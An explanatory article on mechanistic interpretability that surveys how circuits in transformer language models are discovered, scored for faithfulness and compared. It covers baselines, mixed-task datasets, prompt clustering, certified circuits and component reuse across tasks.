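# Consistency Between Partial Explanations of One Neural Network

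## What a partial explanation of a neural network covers

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, and even a small language model has more than a hundred million of them. Nobody decides in advance what any one parameter will do, so researchers have to find out by examining and altering the numbers inside the trained network while it runs.

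Researchers have so far explained neural networks piecemeal. One team works out how a model picks the right name at the end of a sentence, and another how a model adds two-digit numbers. Others train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read some property of the text, such as its language, from the network's internal activity. Each result is a partial explanation, meant to cover only certain inputs, components or features. Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, observes that current methods explain particular data points, circuits or feature directions but never the whole model, and asks whether the local explanations fit together. This is hard to answer, partly because "fit together" can mean several things and partly because it is often unclear how much a given explanation is meant to cover.

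### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later component reads from and adds to.

The components are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear transformation to the stream's contents there. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention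 as mainly routing information and MLP blocks as often transforming features and retrieving facts. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this literature studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Apart from a normalisation step, its final residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all these components. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on this additive structure because it lets them change one term of the sum and observe the downstream effects.

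A model can also be drawn as a computation graph, in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph that is claimed to produce some behaviour.

Some partial explanations describe features rather than components. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations that researchers can interpret as representing something, such as "this text is French". Many researchers look for features because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. The word "feature" can mean either the internal direction or neuron, or the outside property it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the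 two as the vehicle and the content. Two researchers who both report "a French feature" may agree about the content but mean different directions.

Reading activations shows only what information is present. To learn whether the network uses that information, researchers intervene. In an ablation, they replace a component's output during a run and let everything downstream recompute. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over some collection of texts, or its value on one other text. Copying in a value from another run is usually called activation patching, though *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that earlier work called it "causal mediation analysis", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". The term "interchange intervention" is usually used when the purpose is to test what the copied value represents.

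### Finding a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard exercise, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

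To find a circuit for the task, researchers start with a dataset of such prompts and pair each one with a counterfactual prompt that keeps the form of the sentence but removes the clue. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. They also need a numerical measure of the behaviour, which for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

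The next step is to score every edge. The direct way is to run the model on the original prompt, replace the value carried by one edge with its value from the counterfactual run, and record how much the logit difference changes. Repeating this tens of thousands of times per prompt is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's two values by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes at the edge's receiving end. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimate is wrong when the gradient is close to zero at the original prompt but a larger change would affect the output, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the counterfactual input and the original one.

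Each edge has a separate score for each prompt. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual next step. Researchers average each edge's score over the whole dataset, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that still reproduces enough of the model's behaviour on held-out prompts. A common target is 80%. Averaging treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation, and no step in the procedure checks whether this is true.

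"Reproduces enough of the behaviour" is what the field calls faithfulness. To measure it, researchers run the model on the original prompts but feed every edge outside the circuit its counterfactual value. With all edges in the circuit, this is just the normal model. With none, it amounts to running the model on the counterfactual prompt. The score places the circuit between those two ends:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

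Here m is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with everything ablated. As an invented example, suppose m is 3.4 for the full model, 0.4 for the empty circuit, and 2.8 for the candidate circuit. Then f = (2.8 − 0.4) / (3.4 − 0.4) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference in m between the full model and the empty circuit.

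The score f can be above 1 or below 0. Some components reduce the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger one than the full model. With the same invented figures, a circuit that reaches 4.0 has f = 1.2. A circuit can also keep the components that favour "John" and drop those that counteract them. If its logit difference falls to 0.1, below the empty circuit's, f is −0.1. A score of exactly 1 means only that the circuit's average logit difference matches the full model's. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that an IOI circuit had a respectable average score, but its scores varied very widely between individual prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

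A circuit's size also matters, because a circuit containing the whole model trivially scores 1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes the area between the curve and the line f = 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, choosing edges at random gives an area of 0.75, while the better methods for choosing edges give 0.02 or 0.03, so the edges they select are far from arbitrary.

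Wang and colleagues traced the original IOI circuit by hand, before most of this automation existed. They worked backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the other name. The supporting classes include Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

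The circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. That figure is a plain ratio, computed without subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference, so it is not on the same scale as f. Researchers have since proposed other circuits for the same task.

### Where the claim stops

The most visible limit of the 2022 circuit explanation is its inputs, which are fifteen sentence templates filled with names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues tested prompts just outside these templates by adding a harmless sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, so that both names occur twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the original templates, and Wang and colleagues left it outside their analysis. Other explanations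 cover even less. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, defined by a whole dataset, from circuits for a single query, which trace how the model reached one output on one prompt.

A circuit also covers only part of the graph, at a chosen level of detail. The 26-head circuit includes only attention heads because the 2022 study did not intervene on MLP blocks in its main experiments. In preliminary checks, removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm. Removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task, so the circuit depends on MLP blocks that it does not describe. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the workflow that circuit researchers had been following informally. Researchers choose the units (whole heads, single neurons, units split by token position)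 in the step called "Define the scope of the interpretation".

An explanation built from features also applies only to the features that somebody chose or learned. Changing the settings of a learned feature dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers lack a principled basis for preferring either set. Finding one feature that works doesn't rule out others. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

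The fourth limit is the baseline, the value that researchers put in place of whatever they ablate. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." An average over similar sentences removes only the information that varies between those sentences. In the 2022 study, the baseline was each head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. That average still carries the information that a name should come next, so the circuit does not have to include the parts of the model that supply it. Zeros would remove this information too, and the circuit would then have to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

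Whether an edge belongs in a circuit can depend on the value used to ablate it. The clearest example is a toy transformer whose exact program is known because a compiler wrote it into the weights. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries information about each token's position, which the program needs but which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with zeros therefore breaks the program, while replacing it with the value from another input leaves the output the same. The correct circuit must include the edge if ablation uses zeros, but can omit it if ablation uses values from another input.

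This also explains why three circuit-finding algorithms failed to recover the correct circuit when Conmy and colleagues tested them on the toy model. The algorithms replaced activations with values from other inputs, but the reference circuit included edges that are necessary only when the replacement values are zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement value for the algorithms and the reference circuit, and ran all three algorithms edge by edge, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

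Scores for real circuits are similarly sensitive. Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit while varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they replaced activations with averages or single values, and whether they did so at all token positions or only some. The score moved from the original 87% to above 100% under some settings and below 0% under others. They also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Published faithfulness scores are therefore hard to compare, and a claim about a circuit is incomplete without its baseline. With its scope included, the 2022 claim is roughly that these 26 heads achieve 87% of the logit difference on these fifteen templates when all other attention heads are held at their averages over three-name sentences and the MLP blocks are left running.

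### What "consistent" can mean

Once the scopes of two partial explanations of the same network are stated, we can ask whether the explanations agree. This question can mean at least three different things, and answering it in one sense settles less about the others than one might expect.

One way to compare two partial explanations is to check whether they contain the same parts. For circuits, the usual measure is edge overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60. Their overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Edge overlap is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure what the shared parts do. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be less faithful than another circuit with similar overlap. They conclude that overlap is no substitute for measuring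 faithfulness.

Another question is whether two accounts predict the same output for an input and an intervention that both cover. They can be consistent in this sense even if their parts differ completely.

The last question is whether all the accounts can be combined into one that holds across all their scopes. Agreement between every pair does not guarantee this, and Wang explains the mathematical reasons in the 2026 paper on gluing.

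The middle question gives "contradiction" a definite meaning, and pairs of explanations can be sorted by their answers to it. Two accounts are complementary if they are about different things and can both be true. The descriptions of the Duplicate Token Heads and the Name Mover Heads are complementary because they cover successive stages of one computation. Accounts at different levels of detail are also complementary. Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have a single correct decomposition, drawing on the philosophy of biology, where a neuron's firing and the opening of its ion channels are both legitimate mechanisms.

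Two accounts are redundant if each describes parts that suffice for the same behaviour on their own. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Two people who each find a different one of these circuits have both found a perfectly faithful circuit, even though the two circuits have zero edge overlap. Either person would be wrong only if they predicted that the model would fail without their circuit, because the other circuit would still produce the behaviour. Something close to this happened in GPT-2 small. When the researchers removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying.

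Two accounts are incompatible if they predict different outputs for the same input under the same intervention. Mueller and colleagues give a test of the hypothesis that, in two-digit addition, certain features inside the model store whether to carry a one. The model is given 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and researchers overwrite those features with their values from a run on 30 + 47, which does not. If the features hold the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. A rival account, invented here, might say that the same features hold the tens digit of the second number. The swap would then replace the 2 of 25 with the 4 of 47, and the model should answer 17 + 45 = 62. Both accounts predict 42 without the swap, so testing the model on the original sum alone can't distinguish them. They predict different answers after the swap, so at least one of them must be wrong.

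This is why the definition has to include interventions. In Wang's mathematical framework, two explanations that make identical predictions about observable behaviour are interchangeable. That rule is sensible for someone who only wants to forecast outputs. But an account of mechanism also implies what would happen if the network's internals were different, and the carry account and its rival disagree about that. Pluralism about decomposition doesn't reconcile them, since both concern the same features at the same level of detail.

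The definition also implies that two circuits can differ without contradicting each other. A list of edges alone predicts only that the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else in a stated way, and two quite different lists can both pass that test. If the tests used different baselines, as with the two circuits for the toy model that counts the letter x, the lists describe the results of different experiments. The same edge can matter when researchers replace its value with zeros but not when they replace it with its value on another input.

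## How circuit discovery merges different mechanisms within one task

The usual workflow averages each edge's score over the whole dataset, so it can merge edges from different computations into one circuit. Suppose half the prompts are addition problems and half are something else. One edge scores 0.8 on addition and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.4. Another scores 0 on addition and 0.6 on the rest, so it averages 0.3. A third scores 0.1 on every prompt. A two-edge circuit would then contain the first two edges, even though no prompt uses both. Averaging can also hide an edge completely, since one that scores 0.5 on one half and −0.5 on the other averages zero. In both cases, the workflow produces a single circuit that doesn't show that the dataset mixed different computations.

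Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models, first with datasets they mixed on purpose and then with ordinary single-task datasets.

### One circuit from two tasks

The experiments covered IOI, addition ("10 + 50 ="), entity binding and sequence completion. An entity-binding prompt might describe a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". A sequence-completion prompt repeats a list of words and stops just before the end of the last repetition. The models were GPT-2 small and two larger open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

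For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues found one circuit from prompts of the first task, one from prompts of the second, and one from a half-and-half mixture, with 600 prompts each time. Their main method was EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges, and they measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the scores were:

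| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. On entity binding, the mixed circuit scores 0.70 and the single-task circuit scores 0.60. This difference probably means little, because redrawing the test prompts can change entity-binding scores in Llama by about that much.

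The mixed circuit is mostly a merger of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. This suggests that the mixture did not reveal a common mechanism that the single-task datasets missed. The mixed circuit had plenty of room for edges from both circuits, since 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000. A much smaller circuit might have had to leave out part of one mechanism.

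The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. For that pair they also ablated each edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients, and got a similar result.

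Plain edge attribution patching, a cruder estimate, gave the same pattern in only seven of nine cases. One exception was the Llama mixture in the table, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that discovery can merge mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, and that it doesn't always do so.

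Circuit discovery can include the edges of a different mechanism even when only a sizeable minority of the prompts use it. In GPT-2 small, a dataset with 30% indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and 70% sequence completion prompts gave a circuit that was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found from IOI prompts alone. With 40% IOI prompts, the two circuits were equally faithful on IOI.

### Variants of one task

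One task name may cover several computations, so researchers may mix mechanisms by accident, even though few would do so with tasks as different as addition and boxes. For instance, Rai and colleagues cite earlier work on entity binding that found three interacting mechanisms where previous researchers had described a single circuit.

To look for this more widely, they wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some changed the difficulty, such as the number of people or boxes. Others changed the sentence structure, and others the vocabulary, for example by replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They then compared variants that differed in one such respect. For variants i and j, the shortfall in transfer is

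Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where Cᵢ is the circuit found from variant i and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. The formula compares a borrowed circuit with the one found for those prompts.

Transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To estimate the floor, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They did this 2,000 times and took the value that 95% of the differences stayed below. The median floor was 0.056. Across the three models, the 136 pairs came out as follows:

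| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. The totals mostly reflect one task, entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs because it had variants for seven list lengths and eight positions in the list. In sequence completion, every pair transferred both ways.

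The 86 one-way pairs are the hardest to interpret, and Rai and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The mechanism for one variant may include everything the other needs, much as a procedure for adding three numbers can also add two. Or the variants may use different mechanisms whose parts overlap enough for one circuit to work on both.

Their detailed results suggest a third possibility, that the algorithm found a better circuit for one variant than for the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive sentences ("John was given a drink by") scored only 0.52 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on active sentences that mention John first scored 0.85 on them. On the active sentences, the passive circuit scored 0.72 and the active circuit scored 0.85, so transfer fails in that direction. Since the active circuit does better on passive sentences than the passive circuit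 does, the passive circuit is a poor guide to how the model handles them, and the asymmetry may reflect the search more than the model.

The transfer test also ignores overshooting. In Qwen, the circuit found for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two boxes, while the circuit found for two-box lists scored 1.11. This counts as successful transfer because the score doesn't fall short, even though the eight-box circuit produces nearly twice the full model's effect. The two-box circuit does fall short on eight-box lists, so the pair counts as transferring in only one direction.

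The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, because one badly chosen circuit can't easily explain both failures. Three of them, one in each model, compare names with letters in IOI. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. On name prompts, the letters circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. The other four are three pairs of positions in entity binding and one pair of IOI variants in Llama.

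Even these seven are less certain than they look. One of the failures between positions four and eight in Qwen is a shortfall of 0.059, only 0.006 above the noise floor of 0.053. The names circuit in GPT-2 came from prompts with both orders of the two names. When the circuit was found using only prompts that mention the giver first, it scored 0.77 on letter prompts, which closes most of the gap to 0.83. The noise floor doesn't include this variation, because it is computed by redrawing the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. A fairer floor would also include the variation from finding the circuit again with other prompts of the same variant.

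Edge overlap adds little to the case. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, so overlap doesn't separate one-way from two-way transfer. The 0.45 median comes from only seven pairs. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that they share 62% of their edges, and 0.54 means 70%. Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of 0.026, while circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts have an overlap of only 0.58. Pairs that transfer both ways are therefore about as similar as one could expect, and pairs that fail both ways are somewhat less similar.

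Individual cases also go against the trend. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three have an overlap of just 0.36, yet both circuits score 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums.

Entity binding shows a clearer pattern across positions. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring positions in a list of eight have an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap falls steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last positions. Transfer also weakens with distance. The first-position circuit scores 0.27 on last-position prompts, compared with 0.93 for the last-position circuit. A steady decline across eight positions is less likely to be noise than a small difference between medians. It also suggests that the computation changes gradually along the list, in which case any count of distinct mechanisms would be somewhat arbitrary.

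### Grouping the prompts first

If averaging causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to sort the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt, and keep the scores for different prompts separate.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Mark those edges 1 and all others 0.
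3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers, using principal component analysis, and sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each prompt in the group with the nearest average.
4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group, which gives K circuits.

The algorithm receives no labels showing which task or variant a prompt came from. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes.

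On mixtures of different tasks, every group the method produced contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it produced four groups of IOI prompts and three of sequence completion prompts. Circuits from the IOI groups were faithful on IOI and had faithfulness close to zero on almost all sequence completion, and the reverse held for circuits from the sequence completion groups. Circuits from the random groups were faithful on both tasks because each random group contained a mixture of the two.

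Within a single task, the results were weaker. The method's statistical rule for choosing K made too many groups, typically ten where there were two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set K to the known number of variants. Given this number, the method separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. It placed between 87% and 100% of the prompts in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% by chance. The circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed some division in two. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

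Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, and their results support this caution. In Llama, the method perfectly separated two-number sums from three-number sums, even though the circuit for each type worked equally well on the other. Prompts can therefore have different attribution patterns without needing different circuits. The method also relies on accurate attribution scores, so errors in edge attribution patching carry over to the groups. Researchers still have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common and how to assign a new prompt to a group.

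### Circuits for single prompts

Another way to avoid averaging is to find a circuit for each prompt and then compare the circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, a method that traces why each attention head attends where it does.

A head decides how strongly token d should attend to token s by computing a score from their two residual streams:

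A′ = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the two streams and Ω is a matrix built from the head's parameters. The second form uses the singular value decomposition, which splits Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ. The score is high when the attending token's stream points along some uₖ and the other token's stream points along the matching vₖ. Since each stream is a sum of component outputs, the score splits into contributions, each from one component along one direction, which Franco and colleagues call signals.

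ACC++ starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it ranks signals by their effect on the head's attention weight and removes them, largest first, until the weight drops below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure on the components that wrote those signals, working backwards. This takes one forward pass and needs no counterfactual prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges.

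Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the two names. In ABBA order, the recipient comes first ("Mary and John … John gave"). In BABA order, the giver comes first ("John and Mary … John gave"). They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly and clustered the circuits by how many edges and directions each pair shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

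The two approaches agree about GPT-2 small, where Rai and colleagues' grouping method also split IOI prompts roughly by name order. In Qwen and Llama, the method grouped the two orders together, so the split may occur only in some models. Researchers evidently can't infer which differences between prompts will matter just from knowing that two models both perform IOI.

One of the Name Mover Heads, head 9 in layer 9, belongs to the circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labelling system describes as "second item in a parallel pair". The Name Mover Head uses that signal to find Kelly's name and copy it. In an ABBA prompt the recipient is the first item, so that signal can't identify the recipient, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.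 A list of components would miss this difference, because the same head copies the recipient's name in both circuits.

Franco and colleagues found a similar result across languages. They wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by name order, then by language within each order. Circuits for different languages shared many components but often used different signals. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.83), as did languages with closer ancestry (0.88). These correlations are based on only six language pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

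The clusters are more reliable than the explanations of them because they don't depend on the labels, which a language model writes. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed a statistical test for matching the contexts where the signal is strong. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, 31% did. The clusters do depend on which signals ACC++ selects, including a threshold that Franco and colleagues set by a rule of thumb. ACC++ can identify a signal that an MLP block wrote, but not what caused the block to write it.

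### When the circuit depends on the sample

In all these comparisons, the two circuits may differ simply because the discovery procedure is noisy, even if the model processes both sets of prompts in the same way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the data used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, summarise their findings: circuits from EAP-IG changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased, and varied substantially between runs on the same dataset. The overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of one variant's prompts is consistent with this explanation. At that overlap, more than a quarter of each circuit's edges are missing from the other, even though the task and wording are the same.

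Anani and colleagues propose a way to keep only the stable parts of a circuit. They delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability p, run circuit discovery on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions. If an edge appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, say 95%, they include it in the certified circuit. If it is absent from more than that fraction, they certify it as outside the circuit. They abstain on the remaining edges and leave those out too.

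The procedure comes with a guarantee about datasets that differ from the original by up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The formula holds because a run deletes all r of the changed prompts with probability pʳ, and the algorithm then receives the same data from the original and edited datasets. An edge's frequency can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, one edit can lower a frequency of 0.95 by at most 0.4, to 0.55, so the edge still appears in most runs. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, so r is 1.

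According to the theorem, the decision about every certified component stays the same under such edits, with 99.9% confidence. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that a certified edge keeps its majority within r edits, so an edge certified as inside can't become one that most runs exclude. But its frequency could fall to, say, 0.55, which is below the 0.95 needed for certification. The method could then abstain on that edge and drop it from the circuit.

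In GPT-2 small, certification made circuits much smaller. On IOI, the certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since Anani and colleagues tried several values of p and τ for each task and reported the best.

They also found large gains in image classifiers, but their accuracy measure is a doubtful guide to faithfulness. They test each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodile images. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits reached 94% accuracy while the full model reached 7%, so the circuits aren't reproducing the model's behaviour on those images.

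The guarantee doesn't cover the paraphrasing problem either. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, so rewriting all of them counts as 100 substitutions, but the largest radius Anani and colleagues reported was 59. Reaching that radius required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

Certification also doesn't test whether the prompts share a mechanism. With 300 addition prompts, 300 entity-binding prompts and a deletion probability of p = 0.6, a typical run keeps about 120 of each. Averaging should therefore merge the two mechanisms in nearly every run, and the certified circuit would contain edges from both. Heavier deletion could change this. If each run kept a single prompt, an edge that matters only for addition would appear in about half the runs. The method would abstain on that edge and on those that matter only for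 entity binding, leaving only the edges that both tasks use. Anani and colleagues didn't test mixed datasets, so these outcomes are inferences from how the method works.

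## Whether the same components recur and do the same job

A component can appear in several circuits without doing the same job in each. An MLP block might help recall a fact on one prompt and add two digits on another, and both circuits would list it under the same name. When two partial explanations mention the same part, researchers therefore need to check both whether the part really recurs and whether it has the same role. A part has the same role if it responds to the same information and has the same effect on later computation. Recurrence is much easier to measure, and researchers have often treated it as evidence of a shared role.

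### Recurrence within a task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured recurrence on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters.

For each task they took 1,000 prompts and found a separate circuit for each one, by scoring every unit and keeping the top 10%. They did this once with components as the units (attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (between 229,376 and 350,208). The task's circuit S then consists of the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to S:

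Reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i and n is the number of prompts. If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 63 of them are in S, that prompt contributes 0.9. If we picked 10% of the units at random for each prompt, reuse would be about zero, because hardly any unit would appear in half the circuits.

With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Under a stricter rule that counts only components that appear in every prompt's circuit, mean component reuse was 38.5%. Neuron reuse was already close to zero when a neuron had to appear in 85% of the circuits.

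Component overlap is high partly because EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 of them. The model has 234 components in total, so a 10% circuit has room for 24, and nearly all of those selected are MLP blocks. If two circuits each consisted of 24 MLP blocks, they would share at least 22, whatever the prompts were about.

A model can also show high recurrence on tasks it can't do. Li and Subramani repeated the measurement on training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion of about four trillion training tokens and declined afterwards. At that stage the model was still near chance on addition, both parts of ARC and the colour questions. Recurrence alone is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found a learned mechanism.

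### Recurrence across tasks

Li and Subramani tested whether a task's circuit matters by setting all its units to zero and measuring accuracy on 200 new prompts. Zeroing any large set of units does some harm, so they compared the result with that of zeroing a control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as the accuracy with the control zeroed minus the accuracy with the circuit zeroed, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

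A circuit can pass this test because every task needs it. They therefore also removed each task's circuit and measured the damage to the other tasks. Let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit. The specificity gap for A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 75 points on average. The difference is only 5 points, so the addition circuit is barely more important to addition than the circuits for unrelated tasks are.

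They ran everything with a second scoring method too, relevance patching (RelP). The averages were:

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to their task, while neuron circuits are much more specific but few of their neurons recur. The contrast held when the replacement values were averages over altered prompts instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The overall gap for RelP was 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and within about a point of zero in the other three.

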